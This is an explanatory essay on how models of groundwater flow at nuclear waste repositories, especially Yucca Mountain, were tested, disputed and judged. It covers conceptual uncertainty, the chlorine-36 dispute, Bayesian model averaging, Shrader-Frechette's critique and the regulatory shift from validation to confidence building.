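DECOVALEX began in 1991 to test models that combine heat, water flow and the deformation of rock. These affect one another near hot waste because heat makes the rock expand, which can narrow its fractures and change how water moves. In the first stage, teams from 15 organizations worked on three hypothetical problems and six real experiments. In 1999, NRC and SKI still considered such models at an early stage and noted a shortage of suitable experiments to test them. The project's current phase runs until 2027.

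SKB's task force on groundwater flow is now working through a series of validation exercises that start with one fracture and end with a small network. In *Evaluation of Task 10.2.2*, Finsterle (2026) reported on a laboratory test with a block of rock measuring 20 by 20 by 25 centimeters and containing a single natural fracture. Laser scans had recorded the shape of both fracture surfaces. Before seeing the measured flows, four teams used the scans to predict how much water would flow through the fracture as a press squeezed it with up to 40 megapascals, roughly the pressure under 1.5 kilometers of rock.

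Most of the models correctly showed the flow falling steeply at first and then more slowly as the pressure rose, but they overestimated the amount by a factor of ten to several thousand.

Finsterle traces the errors mainly to the width of the gap between the surfaces, which the teams seem to have overestimated. Flow through a narrow gap with smooth, parallel walls is proportional to the cube of the gap's width, so overestimating the width by a factor of about 2.2 makes the predicted flow ten times too high, and a factor of 4.6 makes it a hundred times too high.

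Several teams recalibrated their models after seeing the measurements. Finsterle objects that those measurements could then no longer serve as an independent test. He also found that the teams had generally not stated how accurate their models needed to be, so no one could defensibly say whether the models had passed. Davis and his coauthors had recommended in 1991 that modelers decide on the required accuracy before running a simulation.

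Finsterle wants the larger models to include the uncertainties found in this small block. Later stages of the exercise will compare predictions with the flow into a tunnel and with tracer tests at Äspö, Sweden's underground laboratory, where the modelers will know much less about the shape of each fracture.

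## Uncertainty about the conceptual model and uncertainty about its parameters

DOE sampled about 400 uncertain parameters in its Monte Carlo calculation for Yucca Mountain, but every run of such a calculation uses the same conceptual model. If water moves slowly through the pores of the rock in that model, no sampled value will make it flow through fractures instead.

### Why more runs do not help

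Suppose groundwater has to travel 5 kilometers from a repository to a well. Its speed is

*v = K × i ÷ n*

where K is the hydraulic conductivity, i is the gradient (the drop in water level divided by the distance) and n is the porosity open to flow. The gradient here is 0.001.

| Where the water flows | K (meters per second) | n | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pores | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | about 16,000 years |
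| Pores | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | about 5,000 years |
| Pores | 0.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | about 48,000 years |
| Fractures only | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | about 160 years |

An analyst who assumes flow through the pores and is unsure of K by a factor of three will report a range of about 5,000 to 48,000 years. The 160 years in the last row would require a K 100 times the central value. If the threefold range covers 95% of a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for conductivity, that K is more than eight standard deviations above the center, and about one run in 10 quadrillion would reach it. The analyst would wrongly conclude that a fast journey is practically impossible, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

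The analyst could instead treat porosity as uncertain, with a range from 0.001 to 0.1, and so cover both cases in a single model. *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* (Enemark, Peeters and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a common strategy, in which modelers add detail until uncertainty about the concept becomes uncertainty about a parameter. It warns that such models soon take too much computing to calibrate. The strategy also works only if somebody has thought of the fractures. And if the water flows through either the pores or the fractures, many of the sampled porosities, such as 0.01, may match neither case.

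Enemark and colleagues define conceptual uncertainty as uncertainty that can't be represented by continuously varying a parameter. In practice, the boundary is unclear. In some of the 59 groundwater studies they reviewed, a different pattern of conductivity counted as a new concept, while in others only a different process did.

The distinction matters most when someone uses the results to estimate a probability. In the National Research Council's *Regional Hydrogeology* (1996), the committee that reviewed the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant approved of sampling as a way to handle uncertain data, but said that all the probability curves would be in question if the underlying concepts were too simple or inaccurate. For example, DOE had assumed that if someone drilled into the repository, the main leak would enter one layer of dolomite and spread horizontally. The committee wanted DOE to also examine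 leaks into shallower rock and flow in three dimensions, which sampling within the original model could not have covered.

### How the picture of Yucca Mountain changed

The proposed repository lies about 300 meters down in welded tuff, volcanic ash that fused into dense, heavily fractured rock. A layer of softer, porous tuff with few fractures covers the welded tuff. Hydrologists had to work out how much water gets through that layer and whether it then moves through the pores of the welded rock or through its fractures. Flint, Flint and colleagues give a history of the answers, including some of their own, in *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*.

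In the earliest detailed account, by Scott and others in 1983, about 6 millimeters of water a year entered the mountain and ran down through fractures in the welded tuff. A year later, Montazer and Wilson proposed instead that 4.5 millimeters a year entered the mountain, about 4 of them drained away sideways at the porous layer, and the remaining 0.5 seeped down through the pores of the repository rock. The project followed their account for about ten years.

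Wang and Narasimhan argued in 1985 that fractures stay dry until the rock around them is saturated, because the pores suck the water in. Modelers built this into their codes by treating the fractures and pores in each cell as one material, called an equivalent continuum, with a single water pressure. The pores of the repository rock were only partly full, so in such a model the fractures had to be nearly dry.

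The assumption that fractures and pores share one pressure also limited how large the percolation flux could be in the model. *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2013) reports that simulations at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1980s indicated that no more than 0.5 millimeters a year could pass through the repository rock, because a larger flux would have left the pores wetter than measured. Without the assumption, the same measurements did little to constrain how much water was running down the fractures.

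The 1991 performance assessment was the first for the site to sample its parameters at random. Its analysts set the mean percolation at 1 millimeter a year and, since they did not know how uncertain that was, drew values from an exponential distribution. This is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions when a quantity cannot be negative and only its mean is known. It was a reasonable choice, but the mean itself came from the 1984 account of water draining away sideways. Flint and colleagues report that the assessment gave a flux above 3 millimeters less than a 1% chance. (An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 would give it about 5%, so the two histories do not quite agree.)

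The analysts also ran an alternative model, called "weeps", in which water moved only through fractures, not pores. This early use of alternative concepts let them calculate a much shorter travel time. But as Rechard and colleagues describe the assessment, it used one distribution of percolation throughout, so the second model changed the water's path without increasing the amount of water.

Field measurements then led to higher estimates of infiltration. Hydrologists learned from an 11-year record of moisture in 99 shallow boreholes that most of the water entered on ridges and slopes with thin soil. A 1995 map showed a mean infiltration of 11.6 millimeters a year over an area larger than the repository.

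When modelers put the new infiltration maps into their equivalent-continuum codes, the calculated rock became saturated, which contradicted the measurements. Some of them scaled the maps down until the model no longer produced saturated rock. Robinson and others reduced the average to 1 millimeter, but wrote that there was too much evidence for higher rates to keep scaling the maps down.

The solution was a "dual-permeability" model, which gives fractures and pores separate pressures and lets water pass between them only slowly. Ho and others at Sandia reduced the contact area between the two in the model by a factor of 100, and Ho later suggested reducing it by a factor of at least 10,000. Several millimeters of water a year could then flow down the fractures past fairly dry rock.

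| Date | Water reaching or entering the repository rock | Main path in that rock |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | about 6 mm a year | Fractures |
| 1984 | 0.5 mm a year | Pores |
| 1991 | 1 mm a year on average | Pores, with fractures as an alternative |
| 2000 | about 5–10 mm a year | Fractures |

Estimated travel times through the unsaturated rock fell from around 100,000 years to less than 10,000. Flint and colleagues observe that the conceptual model of 2000 was closer to the 1983 model than to any in between.

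The higher flux is better supported than the ten-thousandfold reduction in contact area, which looks like the kind of adjustment that can make almost any model fit. Evidence for the flux comes from sources unrelated to the codes. Water moving down through rock carries heat, and temperatures in boreholes fit a flux of 5 to 10 millimeters a year. Estimates from bodies of trapped water below the repository level gave about the same flux. However, there was no reliable way to measure it directly, according to the technical appendix *Current Information Regarding Ground Water Flow and Radionuclide Transport*. Observers in the exploratory tunnel saw no dripping fractures, but the ventilation could have dried them.

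DOE filed its license application in 2008, after this change, so its low calculated doses do not depend on the old conceptual model of the mountain. The infiltration estimates used to calculate those doses are still open to dispute. Tyler (2020), in *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal?*, recounts that DOE abandoned the USGS infiltration model in 2005 because of problems with quality-assurance records. Sandia built a replacement that left out most of the local measurements of soil depth and took its soil properties from Hanford in Washington state. The new model generally gave higher infiltration, and the modelers then used a statistical procedure to bring the results closer to earlier estimates.

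### The chlorine-36 dispute

Chlorine-36 measurements, if correct, show that water traveled from the surface to the repository level within 50 years. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere during the 1950s and early 1960s produced large amounts of chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine that reached the ground in rain. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory took a ratio above 1,250 chlorine-36 atoms per million billion chlorine atoms as a sign that water had fallen after the tests. In the late 1990s they washed salts out of rock from the tunnel walls and found such ratios in 37 of 288 samples, from 200 to 300 meters underground.

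Los Alamos scientists attributed the pattern to faults that cut through the porous layer and let a little water bypass it. Their simulations also required soil less than 3 meters thick and infiltration of at least 1 or 2 millimeters a year. Campbell, Wolfsberg and colleagues tested the idea statistically in *Chlorine-36 data at Yucca Mountain* (2003) and generally found support for it. Away from such faults, the water seemed older where the porous layer was thicker.

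DOE asked USGS to check the measurements. USGS's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006) describes drilling 50 new boreholes across two zones where Los Alamos had found many high ratios. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analyzed the first samples after tumbling them in water, which ground up the rock and released too much of its own old chloride. This extra chloride can easily hide a high ratio. If a sample's water has a ratio of 2,000 and the grinding adds an equal amount of rock chloride with a ratio of 50, the mixture has a ratio of 1,025, which is below the threshold.

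The teams switched to soaking the rock gently for an hour, but this did not resolve their disagreement. Around the Sundance fault, USGS and Livermore found ratios of 137 to 615 in 34 samples. Both sides then analyzed rock from one short side tunnel next to the fault. USGS and Livermore got 226 to 717 from six samples, and Los Alamos got 1,016 to 8,558 from seven.

When USGS prepared the salt solutions and the two laboratories processed them separately, the results agreed. The discrepancy therefore probably arose earlier, when people collected, crushed or soaked the rock, or because neighboring pieces of rock differed. USGS recommended further tests for contamination and another study with new samples.

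*Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon* (Cizdziel, 2006) reports a third study, by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Its early results were useless because of contamination the team could not trace. After moving to a cleaner laboratory, the team had time to analyze only seven of its tunnel samples. One, from a fault, gave 1,590, above the threshold, and a second sample from the same fault gave 1,160. The team ran out of time before it could repeat the measurement. It could not use the old samples either, because most were used up and others were in a trailer that someone had sprayed with chlorine bleach after rodents infested it.

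Cizdziel's team also collected water that seeped into the south end of the tunnel after the wet winter of 2005. This water had clearly come down quickly, but its ratios were only 680 to 1,110. The team suggested that rain had already washed most of the bomb-test chlorine out of the thin soil above. If so, a low ratio is poor evidence that water is old, and the low USGS and Livermore results are weaker evidence against fast flow than they seem. Water from some of the rock also contained tritium, another product of the tests. The two sides set different thresholds for tritium, but both accepted that some of the water near faults was modern.

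Tyler writes that the research ended in 2006 because the funding ran out. By then there was fairly good evidence that some water reaches repository depth within decades. Nobody had established whether the highest Los Alamos ratios were real, how common the fast paths are or how much water they carry. Flint and colleagues thought these paths carry only a small fraction of the total. Whatever the answers, the temperature and infiltration data support the broader change to a fracture-flow model.

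### How often concepts fail

Bredehoeft, who with Konikow had objected to the word "validation", later tried to estimate how often new data invalidate the prevailing conceptual model. He called such data a "surprise" in *The conceptualization model problem* (Bredehoeft, 2005), and did not count data that only change a parameter. From what he called limited data, he concluded that surprises occur in 20 to 30% of model analyses. Voss rounds this to about a quarter in *The future of hydrogeology*, an editorial in the same journal issue.

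The figure is rough. Bredehoeft's references include the audits in Nebraska, Arizona and Colorado, so his survey includes some failures that hydrologists already knew about. People also tend to re-examine models that are important or already seem to be failing, which could make the rate too high. But surprises are found only in models that someone checks, so the survey must have missed some wrong concepts.

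Even a rough figure makes a big difference to a small probability. Suppose an assessment calculates a 1% chance that a dose will exceed the limit, and there is a 25% chance that its concept is wrong. Then

*chance of exceeding the limit = 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × (chance if the concept is wrong)*

Nobody knows the last term. If it is zero, the total is 0.75%, and if it is 100%, the total is nearly 26%. So uncertainty about the conceptual model can easily outweigh anything the analyst learns by refining the 1%. A repository site gets much more study than an ordinary aquifer, which may lower the 25%, but predictions for it must also cover a much longer time. Bredehoeft thought long-term predictions made the problem worse.

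He offered no solution, but recommended collecting as much data as practical, with several different methods, and staying ready to change the conceptual model. Both happened at Yucca Mountain, although changing the model took about a decade.

### Keeping several models

Modelers can develop several conceptual models at once and drop each one only when data rule it out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules require an applicant to consider alternative models, published a guide to this approach, *A Comprehensive Strategy of Hydrogeologic Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis for Nuclear Facilities* (2003). In it, Neuman and Wierenga of the University of Arizona explain how to form rival concepts, rank them and make joint predictions. According to Enemark and colleagues, Neuman and Wierenga advised modelers to keep adding alternatives until they could find no other plausible explanation.

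Ideally, a set of models would cover every possibility without overlap. Enemark and colleagues report that few of the studies they reviewed had followed this advice, and that several hydrologists consider a complete set impossible in practice. Still, a modeler who has to look for rival explanations is more likely to find the right one than one defending a single concept. Models developed side by side are also easier to abandon, whereas a team that has spent years on one numerical model can have to rebuild all of it to adopt a new concept.

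Another remedy is expert elicitation, a formal procedure in which specialists study the evidence and each give probabilities for an uncertain quantity. In 1997, members of DOE's panel on the unsaturated zone gave estimates of mean infiltration ranging from 3.9 to 12.7 millimeters a year. Even the lowest was above 3 millimeters, a level the 1991 assessment had given a very low probability of being exceeded. But the panel met after the new boreholes, maps and temperature studies. A similar panel in 1988 would probably have agreed with the prevailing view, because elicitation draws out what experts currently believe. It is useful for showing how far they disagree, here by a factor of three, but much less useful for finding an idea that none of them has had.

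### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of rival models into one. Each model k gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1:

*P(outcome) = w₁ × P(outcome if model 1 is right) + w₂ × P(outcome if model 2 is right) + …*

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

*wₖ = (prior probability of model k × probability of the data if model k is right) ÷ (the same product, added up over all the models)*

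The uncertainty of the combined prediction then splits into two parts:

*total variance = weighted average of the variances within the models + weighted average of (each model's mean − overall mean)²*

The first part is the ordinary uncertainty about parameters, and the second is the disagreement between the concepts.

In the travel-time example, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of conceptual model. The times differ by a factor of 100, so it is easier to use their base-10 logarithms, which are 4.2 for the 16,000 years in the pores and 2.2 for the 160 years in the fractures. A factor-of-three uncertainty in K gives each model a variance of about 0.06. With equal weights, the overall mean is 3.2, each model is 1 unit away from it, and the variance between the models is 1. The choice of model therefore accounts for about 94% of the total variance. Measuring K perfectly would remove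 the other 6%, while finding out whether the water runs in fractures would remove nearly all of it. This comparison is the method's most useful result for deciding what to drill for next.

The average itself is less useful, because neither model predicts that water will arrive then. A logarithm of 3.2 corresponds to about 1,600 years, which is too early for any plausible version of the pore model and too late for the fracture model.

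An average dose can mislead in the same way. Suppose the pore model gives a dose of 0.001 mSv a year and the fracture model gives 0.3, twice EPA's limit for the first 10,000 years. If the fracture model has a weight of 10%, the mean is about 0.03 mSv, a fifth of the limit, so the repository passes despite a 10% chance of delivering twice the permitted dose. If the weight is 50%, the mean is just over the limit and the repository fails. A mean is a defensible basis for a decision, and EPA's rule requires one, but decision-makers should also see each model's result and know where the weights came from.

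The weights also depend on how much people trust the data. Suppose a sample has a 90% chance of showing a high chlorine-36 ratio if there is a fast path, and a 1% chance of showing one because of contamination if there is not. A high ratio then raises the probability of a fast path from 50% to 99%. If the chance of contamination producing a high ratio is 30% instead, the probability rises only to 75%. The three laboratories never agreed on how likely contamination was.

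Model averaging, like any use of Bayes' rule, gives no weight to a conceptual model missing from the list of candidates, and new data may concentrate the weight on a single wrong model.

At Yucca Mountain, though, the better concept was available from the start. Scott and his coauthors had published it in 1983, and the project set it aside. Averaging might have kept fracture flow in the calculations through the 1980s, with some chance assigned to a flow of several millimeters a year. But the concept's weight would have depended on how well it explained the partly dry rock, and modelers then would have tested it with codes in which fractures could not carry water until the pores were full. In those codes, 6 millimeters a year would have soaked the rock, so the 1983 concept would have looked almost impossible. The project's modelers began using calculations in which water could run past dry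 rock only in the 1990s, first crudely in the weeps model and then in more detail with dual-permeability models.

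## Objections to the reasoning used to judge the Yucca Mountain site

In the early 1990s, before the project had settled on fracture flow, Shrader-Frechette argued that its scientists drew conclusions their data could not support. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), she accused them of elementary mistakes in logic. She argued that they treated their ignorance of a problem as proof that there was none, and that they assumed what they had to show. She had also criticized them for extending short records over thousands of years and for relying too much on expert judgment. She concluded that nobody could yet defend permanent disposal at any site without such faulty inferences. Nevada and DOE had both helped to fund her research.

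### The 1992 suitability evaluation

Much of her evidence came from *Report of Early Site Suitability Evaluation of the Potential Repository Site* (Younker, Andrews and colleagues, 1992), which DOE had requested from its contractor SAIC. The report compared Yucca Mountain with DOE's siting guidelines. Each guideline has a qualifying condition that a site must meet, and some also have disqualifying conditions. For example, a site is disqualified if groundwater takes less than 1,000 years to leave the area along paths likely to carry significant amounts of radionuclides.

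The team could support a suitability finding at two levels. A lower-level finding meant that the site appeared suitable but new information could change that. A higher-level finding meant that new information was unlikely to change it, and every member of the team had to agree. These were the results for the period after closure:

| Guideline | No disqualifying condition | Qualifying condition met |
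|---|---|---|
| Groundwater flow | Lower | Lower |
| Erosion | Higher | Higher |
| Dissolution of the rock | Higher | Higher |
| Earthquakes and volcanoes | Higher | Lower |
| Natural resources | Higher | Lower |
| Site ownership | None defined | Higher |
| Geochemistry, rock characteristics, climate | None defined | Lower |

The team judged the site suitable for further study and said DOE needed more information before anyone could recommend building a repository there.

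Fourteen outside experts reviewed the work, according to SAIC's *Report of the Peer Review Panel on the early site suitability evaluation*. Most signed a statement calling the conclusions "balanced and defensible". But the panel also warned that projected rates of volcanism and tectonic activity would have "substantial uncertainties that cannot be quantified using standard statistical methods" (quoted in Shrader-Frechette 1992, *Risk Estimation and Expert Judgment*). One reviewer, the MIT geologist K. V. Hodges, called it "patently absurd" to try to predict the probability of volcanic disruption over 10,000 years. He thought geology was a science of explanation and tectonic predictions were little better than educated guesses.

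A reviewer could consistently agree that nobody had found a disqualifying fault and still doubt that anyone could calculate the chance of a volcano. But DOE needed that probability for its performance assessment, and EPA's later cutoff for leaving out very unlikely events is useful only if someone can estimate how likely those events are.

### The appeal to ignorance

An appeal to ignorance has the form "nobody knows of a way for this to fail, so it will not fail". Shrader-Frechette found one in the team's rule for reaching consensus, under which the team would support at least a lower-level suitability finding if every member judged that "current information does not indicate that the site is unsuitable". She found the same reasoning in a passage on tectonics, where DOE concluded that the evidence did not count against the site because "no mechanisms have been identified" for unacceptable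 releases.

The usual reply is that finding no flaw is evidence that there is none, if a search would probably have found one. Suppose there is an even chance that a site has a serious flaw, and a search that would detect 90% of such flaws finds none. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to about 9%. If the search would detect only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 44%. Shrader-Frechette agrees that it often makes sense to draw a conclusion after an exhaustive search, but she argues that the searches at Yucca Mountain were far from exhaustive.

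The team had stronger grounds for some of its findings than for others. To rule out the disqualifying condition for erosion, it had to establish that the repository could lie at least 200 meters deep, which surveyors can measure. Its case on human intrusion was much weaker. The team admitted that its performance analyses had not quantitatively evaluated disruption by faulting or intrusion, then cited other assessments that had "uncovered no information" likely to disqualify the site. Shrader-Frechette points to a 1990 study by the consultants Golder Associates, which found that the only releases that might exceed EPA's standards were direct releases caused by disruptive events.

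Younker and colleagues were cautious about groundwater, supporting only a lower-level finding because the evidence did not rule out a few fast paths. Six years later, in *State of Nevada and related findings* (1998), the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects cited chlorine-36 from nuclear tests as grounds for disqualifying the site. This went further than the evidence, because the disqualifying condition concerns paths that carry significant amounts of radionuclides, and nobody had established how much water the fast paths carried.

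Shrader-Frechette also objected that the evaluators could answer only "suitable" or "unsuitable", when scientists normally allow a third answer, "uncertain". Several peer reviewers had made the same complaint. She thought most of the panel had approved the report because DOE's guidelines did not permit a "no decision" finding.

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) argued that a lower-level finding already expressed uncertainty. In its *Response to Comments from the U.S. Department of Interior, State of Nevada* (1993), DOE told Clark County that the data could not support a higher-level finding but "clearly do not support a finding that the site is disqualified". This answers much of the logical objection, because the evidence could support the modest claim that the site had not been disqualified so far. But it was misleading to call such a site "suitable". On climate, for example, the county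 quoted the evaluation's admission that scientists had done "virtually no detailed analyses" of the possible effects of future changes, yet the evaluation still found the site suitable.

### Short records and long periods

Shrader-Frechette thought that extrapolating over time was the most serious problem, because it would affect a repository at any site. Project scientists had described experiments lasting 304 days and nine years as "long-term". The local rainfall record covered about 30 years. DOE had nevertheless written that it expected no dissolution of the rock "during the first 10,000 years after repository closure, or thereafter."

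How far a record can support a forecast depends partly on its length. If an event has not happened in a record of *T* years and its rate is constant, the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

*3 ÷ T per year*

Thirty years without an event are therefore compatible with an average of one every ten years. To conclude that the chance of an event in the next 10,000 years is at most 5%, a geologist would need a record of about 600,000 years without one, and would still have to assume that the rate will not change.

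By this measure, her dissolution example is one of her weakest. DOE based its conclusion about dissolution on the kinds of minerals in the rock and on the geologic record, which covers much more than 10,000 years. Scientists also had more than 30 years of climate evidence, including a USGS reconstruction of the region's last 45,000 years, which she cites.

Her case is much better for the waste containers. In some one-year tests at 200 °C, every container made of the reference material failed by stress-corrosion cracking, yet DOE expected containers to last 300 to 1,000 years. Short tests are good at exposing an unsuitable metal, but a metal that survives for a year may still crack after fifty. (DOE later switched to a nickel alloy.)

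She also describes the Maxey Flats site in Kentucky, where a company buried low-level waste in shale. A geologist studied the wells for ten days, found them dry and concluded that water could hardly move through the rock. Others watched the wells for a year and found water in some of them. The operators had predicted that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but within ten years investigators found it two miles away. The example shows that a short study can be badly misleading, but she acknowledges that Maxey Flats and Yucca Mountain differ in geology and design, so it doesn't show that plutonium would travel as fast in Nevada.

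She overstates one risk when she writes that a dangerous earthquake or eruption with a one-in-a-million chance per year is "virtually certain" during the repository's lifetime. The chance is about 1% over 10,000 years and 63% over a million years.

### Begging the question

To beg the question is to assume the conclusion an argument is supposed to prove. Shrader-Frechette uses the term more broadly, for any conclusion that goes well beyond incomplete evidence. One of her examples is the suitability team's claim that the repository would release no "significant amount" of radionuclides. When the reviewer J. H. Bell asked how the team had decided what was significant, the team referred him to a dose model and calculations that were "yet to be completed".

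The team overstated its case, but it did not simply assume its conclusion. The exchange seems to have been about releases while the repository was operating. The team promised the calculations under the guideline for radiological safety, which covers the period before closure. For that period, Younker and colleagues could draw on experience with other nuclear plants, and they supported only a lower-level finding until someone had done the calculations.

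Groundwater travel times are a better example of how much a result can depend on an assumption. When Lincoln County asked about the uncertainty in the travel times used in the evaluation, DOE supplied the results of an earlier Sandia simulation. In it, water took an average of 43,265 years to travel from the repository down to the water table, with a range of 9,345 to 80,095 years. The simulation assumed a percolation flux of 0.5 millimeters a year, which later turned out to be at least ten times too low. Reporting the average as a property of the mountain therefore assumes most of the answer, whereas reporting it as conditional on the flux gives a sound calculation that others can later correct.

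In her book, Shrader-Frechette recommends the second form and praises a government report for its statement that a repository would meet EPA's standards "if" present conditions persisted for 10,000 years. In her 1992 paper, however, she had quoted what appears to be the same sentence as an example of DOE's questionable faith that the future will be like the past. The book's reading is fairer, because a conditional statement does not assert that its condition will hold. But to rely on the statement in a licensing decision, DOE would have to show that the condition was likely.

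### Unsupported expert judgment

Shrader-Frechette objected that project scientists often relied on expert judgment without saying how wrong they might be. Scientists cannot avoid such judgment, and she did not ask them to. NRC staff had also told DOE that its use of expert judgment generally fell short of good practice.

Shrader-Frechette had some evidence that nuclear experts are overconfident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave 90% confidence ranges for the frequency of various reactor accidents. If the ranges had been right, about one in ten of the true values would have fallen outside them. According to her, all the values later obtained from operating experience fell outside the ranges.

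The best example in *Burying Uncertainty* concerns water in fractures at Yucca Mountain. DOE scientists had written that flow was extremely sensitive to the properties of fractures, but that they could simulate partly saturated, fractured rock "without taking fractures into account". *Burying Uncertainty* objected that they had derived this from theory and had not tested it at the site. Within a few years the project changed its models because more water was moving through the fractures than the old models allowed.

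She was not quite right to classify this as an appeal to ignorance, because the scientists had a positive argument from the physics of capillary suction. That argument failed because one of its assumptions did not hold in the mountain. Finding the error required field measurements, since examining the argument's form could not have revealed it. This is a good reason to accept her demand for more measurements.

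In *Science versus educated guessing*, Shrader-Frechette (1996) blamed public hostility to science on scientists who present educated guesses as facts. One fairly simple remedy is to record each expert's estimate so readers can see the disagreement, as DOE's 1997 panel on infiltration did. Another, which DOE said it was considering in its 1993 response to critics, is to let local governments and oversight groups nominate peer reviewers and have an independent group make the final choice.

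### Which mistake to risk

A regulator deciding under uncertainty may accept an unsafe site or reject a safe one. With the same evidence, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. In *Academy Recommendations on the Proposed Yucca Mountain Waste Repository*, Shrader-Frechette asks what risk assessors should do when they cannot minimize both errors, and whether they should assume the worst case or a reasonably probable one.

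Decision theory makes the value judgment explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the site is unsafe. Accepting it has the lower expected cost if

*p × cost of accepting an unsafe site < (1 − p) × cost of rejecting a safe site*

If accepting an unsafe site is as bad as rejecting a safe one, the regulator should accept any site that is more likely safe than unsafe. If accepting an unsafe site is 19 times as bad, the regulator should accept only when *p*, the probability that the site is unsafe, is below 5%. Two regulators could therefore agree that *p* is 20% and still reach opposite decisions. Geologists can help estimate *p*, but measurements of the rock cannot determine how much worse one mistake is than the other.

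The choice also determines who has the burden of proof. Under the suitability team's rule, a site with no proven flaw counted as suitable, so critics had to prove there was one. Shrader-Frechette thought this unfair and suggested the civil lawsuit standard, under which the side with the stronger evidence wins. This standard is surprisingly lenient because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A site with a 49% chance of being unsafe would pass. Her warnings about the harm to future generations would justify a much stricter test.

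How much the team's rule mattered depends on the decision. If DOE wrongly kept a bad site under study, it would waste money but could still reject the site later, whereas a mistaken NRC license would be much harder to undo. It is therefore reasonable to require evidence from critics before stopping the research and from DOE before building. EPA's "reasonable expectation" requirement obliges DOE to provide that evidence before it builds.

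She also alleges bias in the treatment of natural resources, saying that only present conditions could disqualify the site, while future ones could help it qualify. This is partly mistaken, because a site that failed a qualifying condition was also unsuitable, so the prospect of future mining could count against Yucca Mountain. Lincoln County had a better objection, that the team had taken the "foreseeable future" to be 30 years, when the repository would not be closed by then. DOE replied that economic geologists customarily forecast 10 to 30 years ahead. That is a good reason to distrust longer forecasts of mining, but the risk of mining after that period remains.

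### Keeping the waste at the surface

Shrader-Frechette proposed storing the waste above ground for about a century, with monitoring, in places that agreed to take it, while scientists continued to study disposal sites. She acknowledged that most governments and experts preferred burial. Her main arguments were that people could see and repair leaks, that the generation that produced the waste would bear more of the risk, and that later scientists might find a better way to manage it.

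Storage also requires predictions, though more about institutions than about rock. Someone has to guard the waste, replace aging containers and pay for both. Shrader-Frechette herself cites EPA's warning that nobody can count on institutional safeguards for more than a hundred years. She also uses Hanford, Washington, where more than 500,000 gallons of high-level waste leaked from containers, as evidence against burial. But Hanford was a monitored storage site, so the leaks count at least as much against storage.

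She lists the NRC's claim that spent fuel can be stored safely until a repository opens among her examples of appeals to ignorance. If that claim needs more evidence, so does her own plan. She could fairly answer that a forecast about storage is easier to check, because inspectors can examine a container every year and compare its condition with what engineers expected. People can also move the waste if the forecast proves wrong. Storage has this advantage only while inspections continue.

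Waiting until the end of the century to choose a repository site would not remove the need for a long forecast unless scientists found a way to make the waste harmless. Otherwise, whoever chose the site would still have to predict its behavior for at least 10,000 years, with additional observations covering 1% of that time.

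## How regulators replaced validation with confidence building and model support

Anyone proposing a repository has to convince a regulator that the models used to forecast its behavior are good enough, and official definitions of validation from the 1980s set a very high standard. NRC and DOE both wanted assurance that a model matched the real world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in the real system", as Davis and colleagues noted in their 1991 report for NRC.

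NRC's regulations were less demanding than its definition of validation. The main sentence on the subject in its general repository rule, 10 CFR Part 60, used the word "supported" rather than "validated": models "shall be supported by using an appropriate combination of such methods" as field tests, laboratory tests, monitoring and studies of natural analogues.

Davis and colleagues drew a second reason to test models from a 1986 court case. EPA had used a computer code called CRSTER to set limits on sulfur dioxide from two power plants in Ohio. A federal appeals court ruled that EPA had acted arbitrarily, because nobody had compared the code's predictions with measurements at those plants. EPA could have measured the air nearby, but DOE could not measure a future dose, so it needed another way to defend its models in court.

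### From a correct model to an adequate one

The U.S. Department of Energy's first attempt at a validation procedure was *A Validation Methodology for Performance-Assessment Models* (1989), a draft written by modelers, experimenters and quality-assurance staff. Modelers would list every assumption in a model, give the technical basis for each and estimate how much it affected the results. They would test the important assumptions that lacked evidence, then submit the whole record to a committee of about six experts from outside the program. The committee could call for major or minor changes, or certify the model as valid for its intended use. It would review certified models again as new data arrived.

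DOE acknowledged in the draft that the IAEA's definition did not strictly suit predictions that could not be compared with measurements, and it substituted its own. Under DOE's definition, a model was valid if it was adequate for the problem, was developed logically with the best available technology, and was supported by good data, and if its limitations were understood. A model could meet all these conditions and still be wrong about the dose in 10,000 years. DOE had stopped claiming that a valid model matched reality but kept the word "valid", a practice Oreskes and her coauthors later objected to.

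The draft also did not specify how closely a model had to match an experiment. Each committee would set its own criteria, and DOE expected the committees to accept larger mismatches in models of natural systems than in models of engineered ones. This is realistic because rock is harder to characterize than metal, but it applies the loosest criteria to the most uncertain models. DOE also saw a risk that regulations might require more accuracy than any model could achieve, and it urged that someone find out soon whether they did.

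In 1991, Davis and colleagues concluded that repository models "can never be validated". They redefined validation as a process of building confidence that does not end in a validated model. They argued that a regulator needs only a description good enough for the decision, even though a scientist may want a complete explanation of what happens in the rock.

In their view, the regulator should judge whether a model is good enough by whether the tests were relevant to its use, how many tests there were, how well the model did in them, and how well it agreed with other information about the site. For a groundwater model, that information could include the water's age and chemistry. They also suggested testing the model at a place with similar geology but a much wetter climate. This resembles the hardest of Klemeš's tests and would suit Yucca Mountain well.

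### The 1999 strategy

NRC and Swedish regulatory staff had been working on a joint approach since at least 1994, when they presented a summary, *Model validation from a regulatory perspective*, and wrote that full scientific validation "may be impossible". By 1999, in the white paper NUREG-1636, NRC and SKI staff were calling it "a practical impossibility", partly because nobody could test the models over the relevant distances and times. Another reason was that site data are few and imprecise, so a mismatch with measurements could come from either the model or its inputs.

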